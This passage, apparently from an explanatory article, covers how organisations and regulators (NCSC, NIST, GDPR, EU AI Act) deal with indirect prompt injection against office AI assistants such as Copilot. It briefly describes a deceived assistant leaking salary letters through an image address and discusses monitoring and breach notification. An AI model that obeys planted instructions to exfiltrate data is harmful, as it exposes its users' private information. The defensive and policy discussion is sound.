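David C's article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to limit the damage a deceived model can do and to monitor their systems. It suggests logging the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, and recommends watching for failed calls because an attacker will probably cause some while refining an attack. A firm that builds its own agent can do all of this, but a Copilot customer can do only part of it and has to ask Microsoft about the rest.

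The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards that private companies can choose to adopt. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for evidence on how to secure agents, including against indirect prompt injection. This work should eventually give buyers a common list of questions to ask vendors, but it does not require vendors to fix a flaw by a set date.

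European law imposes duties on both the clerk's firm and the assistant's provider. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, covers personal data, such as the salary letters in a mailbox, but not a price list with no names in it. Under the GDPR, the firm is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. The provider is normally a processor, which handles the data on the firm's behalf. Both must take security measures appropriate to the risk. The firm may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and the contract must let it carry out audits.

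If personal data leaks, the processor must tell the controller without undue delay after learning of it. The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the leak itself, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected.

These deadlines start only when somebody notices the breach. If an attacker copies the salary letters through an image address and neither the firm nor Microsoft realises, the 72 hours never begin. The duty to notify covers only actual breaches, so a provider that repairs a dangerous flaw and finds no sign of a theft doesn't have to notify anyone under these rules. Searching its logs thoroughly may therefore give a provider duties it would have avoided by searching less. The general duty to keep data secure limits the advantage of searching less, because an authority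 can ask why a company had no means of detecting a leak.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what the system is for. An assistant that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, while one that looks up suppliers' prices normally does not. Providers of high-risk systems must make them resilient to outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, and the systems must record events automatically. Employers and other users must monitor the systems and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

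Since 2 August 2025, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties. They must test the models against attacks, protect them with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the authorities. The cybersecurity duty covers the model and the machines it runs on, so it is meant to prevent theft of the model more than its use to read the clerk's mail. For an ordinary office assistant, the GDPR remains the more important of the two laws.
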